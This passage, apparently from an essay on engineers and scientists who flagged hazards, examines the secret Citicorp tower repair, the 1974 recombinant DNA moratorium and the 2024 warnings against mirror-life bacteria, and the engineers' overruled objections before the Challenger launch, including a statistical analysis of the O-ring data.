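LeMessurier considered saying nothing, since apart from him only Davenport understood the full danger, and Davenport would not reveal it on his own. He also thought of suicide. He expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace if he spoke. On 31 July he told the architect's lawyer, who advised him to speak to his liability insurer before telling Citicorp. Someone at the insurer warned him not to discuss it with anyone else. The insurer's lawyers met him the next day and brought in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer for the World Trade Center, who thought the problem was very serious. Everyone at the meeting agreed that Citicorp had to know.

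On 2 August, LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, warned John Reed, an executive vice-president of the bank who had trained as an engineer. LeMessurier proposed having welders strengthen the joints from inside the building at night, which he estimated would cost $1 million. Reed returned that day with the chairman, Walter Wriston, who offered his support.

Welders worked from eight in the evening until four in the morning, covering more than 200 joints with steel plates two inches thick. On 1 September, Hurricane Ella headed towards New York. LeMessurier had started with the most critical joints and estimated that the tower, with its damper running, could already withstand a storm expected once in 200 years. The hurricane turned out to sea. By October the tower could withstand a 700-year storm without the damper.

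The bank told the public that its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger" and presented the work as extra caution in response to new wind data. LeMessurier had suggested the wind data as a cover story. He told city officials the truth on 8 August, but the acting building commissioner repeated the bank's version to reporters. A newspaper strike began the next day, before a *New York Times* reporter could question LeMessurier.

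Citicorp, the city and the Red Cross secretly planned to evacuate the tower and, according to Kremer, 156 surrounding blocks if forecasters saw a dangerous storm coming. LeMessurier defended the deception as a way to avoid needless terror. That argument has some merit for hurricanes, which give hours or days of warning. But Robertson was more worried about a sudden tornado, which would leave no time to evacuate. The deception also kept people nearby from deciding for themselves whether to stay away. In 1998 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a very similar case and concluded that fear of panic did not justify keeping thousands of people uninformed for so long.

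The secrecy also kept other engineers from learning about the problem for 17 years. In April 1995, a month before the New Yorker article appeared, LeMessurier discussed the tower at length in a conference paper but left out the crisis. According to Kremer, LeMessurier also told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that another fifty-storey building was likely to collapse, but refused to name it. If he believed that, he should have told its owner or the authorities, whatever he thought about alarming the public. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of a 2025 book by Michael Greenburg, says the book's account of LeMessurier's motives takes away some, but not all, of the credit for his confession.

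### Did the tower need the repair?

Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since questioned whether quartering winds, which strike a building's corner, were the danger. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), Park, Duthinh and colleagues modelled a similar tower using wind-tunnel measurements taken at 400 points on its surface, a thousand times a second. They calculated how the forces on each part changed from moment to moment, which engineers could not do in 1978. The overturning moment, the tendency of the wind to topple the building, peaked 34% lower in a quartering wind than in a wind that struck one face squarely. The braces they examined used 53–61% of their capacity in a quartering wind and 72–82% in a face wind.

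Wind blowing straight at one face of the tower creates turbulence, with swirls of air that shake the tower from side to side. NIST's *Blown Away* explains that this sideways motion produces the largest loads.

The 2019 study had two important limits: it used a building on open ground instead of in Manhattan, and it lacked the results of Citicorp's wind-tunnel tests. Duthinh later examined those results and a lecture by LeMessurier in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*. Davenport's original tests, which included the surrounding buildings, had also found that face winds caused the larger overturning moments. Duthinh suggests that LeMessurier treated a corner wind as two full face winds and assumed that their effects peaked at the same instant, which they do not. This treatment would double the load in some braces.

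NIST concludes that the strengthening would have been unnecessary if the building was already safe in face winds. It may not have been, because LeMessurier's staff had left out the safety margin for the bolts, and the bolts' strength in face winds depended on that margin too. Duthinh calls the doubled load the main reason for the repair, but not the only one. His work casts serious doubt on LeMessurier's odds of 1 in 16, but it does not show that the original bolts were strong enough.

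Even if the alarm was false, LeMessurier's decision to report the danger was reasonable. Davenport and Robertson, two of the best-qualified people available, took it seriously, and nobody could then run the calculation that might have reassured them. The repair cost at least $4 million, and possibly $8 million or more, on a building that had cost $175 million and held thousands of people.

### Rank, fault and liability

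Hirai and LeMessurier both had high standing, and both could speak to the people who controlled the money. LeMessurier ran his own firm, and he and Stubbins reached a senior executive of the bank two days after he first told anyone outside his circle. Applegate was also a senior engineer, but he worked for Convair, and only McDonnell Douglas could change the aircraft's design. His memo had to go through Convair's managers first. The engineers at TEPCO could reach their executives but could not overrule them.

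It also helped that LeMessurier was reporting his own mistake. Nobody could suspect him of shifting the blame, and he didn't have to prove that someone else was at fault. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the repair, recalled his approach to city officials as "I got a problem, I made the problem, let's fix the problem." Responsibility for the DC-10 was split between two companies, and raising the danger meant reopening their dispute over it. Hirai had the easiest position of the three. Tohoku Electric had not yet built any of the Onagawa plant, so his colleagues could accept the more expensive design he wanted without admitting an error.

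Fear of liability encouraged silence at both Convair and LeMessurier's insurer, but Convair and Citicorp had different incentives. Convair could hope that no door would open, or that McDonnell Douglas would pay if one did. Citicorp owned the tower and had staff inside, so it stood to lose far more from a collapse than from a repair. It later asked LeMessurier and Stubbins to cover its costs and settled for $2 million, the amount LeMessurier's insurer had agreed to pay. LeMessurier expected his premiums to rise. According to *William LeMessurier* (Whitbeck and Plosky, 2006), his secretary persuaded the insurers that he had prevented one of the worst disasters in insurance history, and they lowered his premium.

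## Biologists who halted their own research, 1971–1975 and since 2024

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to stop two kinds of genetic experiment. Several of the eleven were doing closely related work. Applegate had a failed test of the DC-10's door and LeMessurier had his calculation, but these scientists knew only that nobody could predict what the experiments might release. Laboratories complied for about seven months, until a conference agreed on rules for resuming. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked for an indefinite halt to attempts to build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, and so far nobody appears to be making such bacteria.

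### Joining DNA from different species

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from more than one source, often from different species. They cut the source DNA with enzymes called restriction endonucleases, many of which leave short single strands at the cut ends. These ends stick to matching ends on other DNA, so a researcher can join a piece of frog DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. The researcher then puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the frog DNA along with its own each time it divides.

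Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was doing this kind of work with SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. In 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called him to object. *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories used, also lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that if SV40's tumour genes got into *E. coli*, the bacteria might carry them into laboratory workers.

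According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put his hybrid DNA into bacteria. He postponed further experiments anyway, because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many biochemists entering the field treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

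Pollack had no authority over Berg and no evidence that anyone had been harmed. His call worked because Berg accepted that he had to show the experiment was safe, although he stood to lose time in a competitive field.

### The letter of July 1974

In January 1973 Berg held a meeting on laboratory safety at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Other researchers kept working, and by that summer Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a plasmid with genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where the genes worked. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids that year wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking it to consider the hazards, and its president asked Berg for advice.

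Berg's committee published its answer in *Science*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance genes
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

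The committee asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans to put other animal DNA into bacteria, not to stop such work. The halt would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The committee called for an international meeting early in 1975. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to oversee safety experiments and draw up guidelines. In the letter, the committee conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

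Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says everyone observed the moratorium and calls it the first in the history of science. TIME's *Doomsday* compared it to the physicists' attempt to keep fission results secret in 1939. But Szilard had asked his colleagues to continue their experiments and withhold the papers, while Berg asked his not to do the experiments.

### Asilomar and the containment rules

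About 150 scientists (TIME counted 134) met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. An NIH committee turned their recommendations into guidelines, which the agency issued in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

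| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | A laboratory under negative pressure, so that air leaks in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, of which about 1 bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
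| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

Physical containment made a spill less likely, and biological containment, which relied on a weakened strain, made it less serious. A litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion bacteria, so some 10,000 might still survive a one-litre spill of an EK2 strain.

Grading the experiments also let researchers begin with the safer ones and learn from them. The guidelines could be amended, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

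### Why rival laboratories complied

Only a few groups could do these experiments in 1974, and they knew one another. NIH paid for the vast majority of American work on recombinant DNA, so a laboratory that broke the halt would soon have had to ask NIH for money. Complying delayed a laboratory by only a few months, and its rivals faced the same delay. The letter also said when scientists would meet to discuss resuming, which made the request easier to accept than an open-ended ban.

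The signatories were giving up something too, since the letter cites recent experiments by four of them, Cohen, Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness. Joliot's team had been able to dismiss Szilard's pact as the idea of two outsiders, but nobody could say that of Berg's committee, which also included James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. AI Impacts suggests that such prestige matters in general, because scientific communities are small and a few prestigious members influence them heavily.

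Commercial interests might have changed the outcome. Boyer co-founded Genentech, a company built on the new technique, in 1976, after the halt ended. If investors had already been waiting for a product in 1974, a seven-month delay might have looked much more expensive. But all the favourable conditions were present at once, so this one case cannot show which were necessary.

### Objections to Asilomar

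The scientists who wanted to do the research decided how dangerous it was. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years later, describes the participants as "an elite group", and members of the public had no vote. Defenders can reply that few other people understood the experiments, that journalists were in the room, and that legal controls later proposed in Congress never passed. This defence is good for the decision to stop but weaker for the decision to resume, because only stopping went against the scientists' own interests.

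Another objection is that the 1974 letter covered only accidents and did not mention weapons. A voluntary halt among grant-funded laboratories could hardly have restrained a secret military programme, such as the one the Soviet Union ran despite an international ban on biological weapons. But containment rules do nothing to stop someone from releasing a dangerous organism on purpose, and the scientists left that problem to others.

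The danger turned out to be much smaller than Pollack had feared, so the moratorium probably averted no disaster. But nobody had the data to know this in 1974, and the delay was short. The National Library of Medicine also credits the scientists' caution with easing public fears, which may have spared the field harsher controls later. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," Berg said in a 1977 interview recounted in the history of science magazine Distillations, but he did not know whether he would do it again.

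### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses just one. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA of right-handed nucleotides. Enzymes and immune receptors work by fitting the shapes of other molecules, so they often cannot act on the mirror form. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that people can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it. Drug makers already use this effect in drugs such as etelcalcetide, which is given to dialysis patients. It consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, which the body's enzymes cannot easily break down.

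A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once. Scientists might make one by learning to assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts and then repeating the procedure with mirror parts.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains why mirror bacteria might be so dangerous. To trigger antibodies against an invader, immune cells usually need to cut up its proteins and display the fragments to other immune cells. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted this cutting and have not reliably triggered antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria could enter the same way and might then multiply unchecked. Outdoors, the viruses that kill bacteria could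 not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

Mirror bacteria might find enough to eat even though most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues argue that many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients. Engineers could also give the bacteria a way to use ordinary glucose.

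The reversed molecules might also make infection harder, since many germs infect a host by binding to particular molecules on its cells. Adamala and colleagues answer that mirror bacteria might not need to bind to anything if the immune system failed to clear them. This is plausible, but nobody has observed it because no mirror bacterium exists.

### The warning of December 2024

In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on mirror life, Smith (2025) traces the worry back to a 1992 letter in *Science*, which warned that mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life. Public funders nevertheless supported work towards creating it. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) mentions projects funded by the European Union, the United States and China, some as recent as 2019.

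Some of the 38 authors had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group said they had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Their reversal makes it hard to accuse them of attacking a rival field, though it does not prove that they are right.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also called on funders to refuse such projects and on governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. It argued that graded containment, adopted for recombinant DNA research in 1976, would not be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but once it existed, someone else could remove that dependence fairly easily.

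The group asked for no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine, or on most research into synthetic cells.

### What funders and governments did

In February 2025, after a meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life without convincing evidence of safety. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating it had stopped. Several American funders said they would not fund such research. The main British funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist.

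In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The United States went further in July, when *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also report any such work that someone else funds. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational design, and according to another footnote, stopping all American research of this kind would take a new law.

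These bodies did not all reach their views independently. Matthew Nicotra, one of the *Science* authors, also co-wrote *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that urges the United States to start work on legislation and treaties now. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works with the *Science* authors, asked the US National Academies to hold their September 2025 workshop on the subject.

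### Where scientists disagree

Not all speakers at that workshop agreed with the warning. The National Academies record the views that natural barriers may limit progress towards a mirror organism and that it is "currently premature" to identify ways to reduce the risk. The campaign group GMWatch cites some critics of risky virus research who called the warning a distraction from experiments that could start a pandemic now.

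People who oppose mirror life disagree about how early research should stop. Much of the argument concerns the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also supply one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell. Some scientists consider it a red line, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The UK government has warned that restricting mirror components could harm legitimate drug research, and suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA instead.

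The benefits of a complete mirror organism are also in dispute. NTI's *Risky Business* says that mirror life offers "no practical benefit". The UK government's advice is less dismissive, because a mirror bacterium might be able to produce some promising mirror molecules that chemists cannot yet make in bulk. Adamala and colleagues say there are other ways to make such molecules. If those methods stay expensive, somebody will have a commercial reason to reconsider making a mirror bacterium.

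### A short halt and an indefinite one

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| State of the work | Laboratories could already do it | Probably 10 to 30 years away |
| What scientists gave up | Useful experiments, for some months | A distant goal |
| Commercial stakes | Small at the time | Small for organisms, larger for mirror molecules |
| Who could do it | A few laboratories, most with NIH money | Nobody yet, but possibly many later |
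| When the halt ends | After a review, planned for early 1975 | Only if evidence shows that mirror life is safe |

Scientists lose little by giving up something they cannot yet make, so their compliance is weak evidence that they would hold back once they could make it. Berg's colleagues showed more restraint by pausing experiments they could already do, but the pause lasted only seven months.

A simple calculation shows how much the number of actors and the length of a halt matter. Suppose that *n* actors could break it, and that each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody breaks it in *t* years is:

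P(nobody breaks it) = (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If *p*, the yearly chance that any one actor breaks the pause, is 1%, ten laboratories have a 94% chance of going seven months without a violation. Twenty actors have only a 2% chance of going twenty years without one, or 67% if laws and funding rules cut *p* to 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a norm that worked in 1974 might fail over decades for this reason. The consequences of failure also differ, since a single escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall.

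More people will probably become able to make mirror life. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell nicknamed SpudCell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It uses ordinary molecules and is not fully alive, but the same methods might one day work with mirror parts. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues still estimated in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* in November 2026 that mirror life was ten to 30 years away.

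No group is known to be building a mirror organism. Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the RAND strategy says that some laboratories have "articulated the goal" of making a mirror cell, but it does not name them, and they may be the laboratories whose projects stopped.

A norm that depends on prestige can also collapse when one prestigious person abandons it. AI Impacts describes how climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts also doubts that a taboo would work in AI, the subject of the 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, because so many people have already built careers in it. Hardly anyone has built a career on mirror bacteria yet, so a government ban now would put few people out of work.

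## Challenger and Columbia, 1986 and 2003

Paul Berg postponed his own experiment because he could not be certain it was safe. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle had no such power, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, twice expected them to show it was dangerous. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. In January 2003, NASA engineers asked for pictures of a wing that a piece of foam had struck. Managers did not obtain them, and *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth. All seven people aboard each shuttle died.

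### The booster joint

Thiokol shipped each booster, a steel tube, in segments that workers stacked at the launch site. The lower rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the rim of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, ran around the joint to keep hot gas in. The primary ring was nearer the fuel, and the secondary ring was its backup. Putty on the inside was supposed to shield both rings.

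At ignition, the pressure inside rose to nearly 70 times that of the atmosphere in about 0.6 seconds. The tube bulged, which pulled the two faces of the joint slightly apart. The O-rings squashed between them had to spring back and fill the widening gap. Gas pressure helped push the primary ring into place, but if it sealed late, gas could blow past it and burn away the rubber. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described this as a race between sealing and erosion. In tests, the backup ring could follow the metal for the first 170 milliseconds. After that, it was much less likely to seal.

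Cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. Boisjoly compared the difference to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In early 1985 his colleague Arnold Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two plates, then pulled them apart at roughly the speed a real joint opens. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when he stopped the test after ten minutes.

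No hot gas pushed on the ring in the plate test, so the result did not directly predict how the ring would behave in a rocket. Thiokol had also fired four boosters on the ground with their O-rings at 47–50°F, and the seals had held. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) call the test results a "mixed bag".

### Boisjoly's memo of July 1985

Thompson ran his test because of a flight in January 1985 that followed record cold in Florida. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) at launch, the coldest of any flight so far. Gas had passed the primary ring in two of the joints between segments, and Boisjoly, who inspected the parts, found the grease behind the rings as black as coal. In April, a primary ring in another shuttle's nozzle joint, near the bottom of the booster, never sealed, and the gas began to erode the backup ring.

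On 31 July, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the backup might not keep up with the opening gap. If the joint failed, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order—loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on the problem. Thiokol had a team working on it before the accident, but he found that it made slow progress and got poor support from management.

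NASA headquarters asked for a briefing on the seals, which Thiokol gave on 19 August. Thiokol called the lack of a good backup in these joints "most critical" but judged it safe to keep flying if the joints passed a leak test. Waiting for a new design would have grounded the shuttle for about two years. In September, Boisjoly listed the data his team needed to find the cause of the damage, including the air temperature at every launch. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers received none of it.

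### The night before the launch

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, investigated the accident. Testimony to the commission allows an almost hour-by-hour account of the decision to launch.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 18°F overnight at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and about 26°F at the planned launch time. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, met his engineers and called his superior Allan McDonald, the company's liaison at Kennedy. McDonald told him the launch temperature should be an engineering decision and asked for a presentation. He also had NASA set up a conference call with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

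The main call began at about 8.45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some of them handwritten. Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the lowest temperature at which the O-rings had flown, and nobody had calculated that a joint would fail at 52. Robison and colleagues say the engineers privately thought that no shuttle should fly until someone had fixed the joint. They had lost that argument in August, so they asked for a temperature limit instead.

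Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, argued against the limit. Gas had also blown past an O-ring at 75°F, in October 1985, so temperature did not seem to separate bad flights from good ones. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though Mulloy later confirmed to the Commission that these used a test device and not a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) gives Mulloy's words as Ebeling remembered them: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission he might have used some of those words, but only to ask whether the data supported a limit of 53°F.

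George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He could only say that the soot on the 53°F flight had been far worse than on the 75°F one, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of them, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. According to Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, someone reminded the managers of tests in which an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. The managers also reasoned that the backup ring would be in position if the primary ring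 leaked. Mason said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then agreed to the launch.

Thiokol had financial reasons to please NASA. According to Michigan Public, its contract was worth $800 million, was due for renewal that year and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

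When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Joseph Kilminster, the vice-president for the boosters, read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke, so the people at Marshall and Kennedy did not hear that the engineers still objected. Brian Russell, one of the engineers in Utah, still regrets his silence.

McDonald had argued with Mulloy at Kennedy while the managers in Utah conferred. He did not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he took to be the lowest temperature the rocket was qualified for. Hardy then asked for Thiokol's new recommendation in writing. McDonald later said that he refused to sign it. Mulloy testified that he knew of no such request and that Kilminster signed all these documents anyway. Kilminster signed the recommendation in Utah and faxed it to Florida, so McDonald's signature was not essential.

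McDonald kept arguing after the call. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and gave two more reasons to wait: ice on the launch pad and high seas where ships were to recover the boosters. NASA's managers told him these were not his concern but they would pass his points on. At about 11.30 p.m. they phoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and discussed the ships and the ice but not the O-rings. Four senior officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

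*Challenger* lifted off at 11.38 the next morning, with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). A joint in the right-hand booster leaked.

### The missing comparison

Mulloy's example of the 75°F flight was persuasive because people were comparing damaged flights with each other. The undamaged flights gave a different picture. According to the Commission's findings, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) printed them, only four of the 21 launches in air at 61°F or warmer had damaged O-rings, while every colder launch did. There had been 24 launches before *Challenger*, so three were colder and seven had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been:

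(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) ≈ 0.017

That is about 1 in 58. This figure somewhat overstates how unlikely the result was, because the Commission chose 61°F as the dividing line after seeing the results.

Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, published a fuller analysis in 1989. Part of their data, described by Hancock (2020), in *Case Study*, is the number of primary O-rings with erosion or blow-by on each flight, out of the six in the joints between segments. They fitted a logistic curve, which relates temperature to a probability and always stays between 0 and 1. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* repeats the calculation for 23 flights. If *T* is the temperature of the joint in degrees Fahrenheit, the chance that any one ring suffers damage is:

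*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(5.085 − 0.1156*T*)))

At 70°F, the part in the inner brackets is 5.085 − 8.092, or about −3.0. Since e³ is about 20, *p* is about 1 in 21. The same steps give the other rows:

| Temperature of the joint | Chance that one ring suffers damage | Expected number of damaged rings out of six | Chance of at least one damaged ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 5% | 0.3 | 25% |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 | 84% |
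| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that damage to one ring does not affect the others.

The figures for 31°F are an extrapolation, because no shuttle had flown with its joints below 53°F. The curve might bend between those temperatures, and the few cold flights leave its slope uncertain, with a standard error about 40% as large as the slope. Fitting the curve to a different count of the damage, as the Toronto page also does, raises the chance at 31°F from 82% to 99%. Any exact percentage therefore has much weaker support in the data than the claim that cold made damage more likely.

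Every damaged joint before *Challenger* had held, so earlier damage did not prove that a joint would fail. Dalal and his colleagues estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. If the true figure was close to 13%, the launch was more likely to succeed than to fail. A 13% chance of killing seven people was a very good reason to wait for a warmer day, but no engineer could have proved that the joint would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, similarly told Boisjoly that he could not have proved all the seals would fail, because five of them didn't fail that day.

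### Why did they launch?

The Rogers Commission blamed the way NASA and Thiokol made the decision. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's habit of trying to solve serious problems without telling the rest of NASA. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He said he did not notice the change until several days later.

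Because Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, the company could have stopped the launch by repeating its original recommendation against it. This gave Thiokol something close to Frances Kelsey's legal veto, but its managers decided whether to use it, and Boisjoly and Thompson could only try to persuade them.

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damaged O-rings in the years before the launch. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people see a departure from the design, no disaster follows, and they gradually start treating it as normal. The record of the O-rings fits her description. Engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They worked out how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal, and then judged later damage against that margin. The Rogers Commission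 reports that in February 1985 Thiokol named cold as a factor in the blow-by and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". That July, Mulloy put a formal constraint on further launches because of the damage to the nozzle joint, but he then waived it for every flight up to *Challenger*.

Vaughan's account explains why experienced managers saw no emergency on 27 January. By their own standards, the evidence resembled what they had accepted many times before, and Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying in ordinary conditions. It explains less well why he and Thompson objected that night, since they had taken part in many of the same reviews. They may have objected because the forecast was so far below 53°F that the earlier flights no longer reassured them.

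Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers. He argued in *Visual Explanations* that they had the right theory but that none of their 13 charts set temperature against damage. The charts gave temperatures for only two flights. Tufte drew one graph of all the flights and claimed that if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He also complained that they had arranged the data by launch date instead of by temperature, as Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence* (2012) recounts.

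Boisjoly replied in the paper he wrote with Robison and two others. They made three main points:

- The engineers could not have drawn the graph, because they had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures four months earlier and received nothing.
- Tufte's graph adds all kinds of damage into a single score, while the engineers feared one thing in particular, that a cold ring would not seal in time.
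- The graph mixes air temperatures with calculated O-ring temperatures, which could differ by more than 10 degrees. Before the flight of January 1985, the air had warmed to 64°F while the rings were still at 53°F.

Boisjoly had an obvious interest in this defence, but the unanswered request for data is a strong argument against blaming the engineers. They had no temperatures to plot for most flights. *Examples and applications*, an online statistics text, gives the common but incorrect explanation that a plot of O-ring incidents omitted the undamaged flights because people thought they carried no information about temperature.

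Despite their reply, the comparison could still have helped. At any time in 1985, somebody at NASA or Thiokol could have looked up the weather at 24 launches, and a rough graph would have weakened Mulloy's best argument. The graph might not have changed the decision, because it would have shown a higher risk, not a certain failure. Some people at NASA also distrusted this kind of evidence. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "statistics don't count for anything".

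### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

NASA's witnesses at first told the Commission almost nothing about the conference call. At a closed hearing on 10 February, Mulloy said that everyone had concluded there was no problem with the temperature. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, spoke up to say that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to come to the front and repeat it.

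Boisjoly testified too, and gave the Commission his memos and his notes of the meeting. Weil quotes him in *Whistleblowing* as saying that the notes were the only ones made at the time, and that they forced the investigators to look at management as well as the joint. He and Ebeling also told reporters from National Public Radio about the call, although Thiokol had ordered them not to talk. The broadcast on 20 February made the argument public.

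On the night of the call, Boisjoly and his colleagues kept their objections inside the two organisations. They went outside the company only after the accident, which is why Weil finds it difficult to call Boisjoly a whistleblower in the usual sense. His evidence could still affect the redesign and the rules for later flights.

Thiokol's staff and managers shunned Boisjoly after he testified, according to *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle* (McDonough, 2021). The company took him off space work. He went on medical leave with post-traumatic stress disorder and resigned soon afterwards. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, hugged him after his testimony, and he later said she was the only person who had shown him support. He started a forensic engineering business and gave more than 300 talks on ethics.

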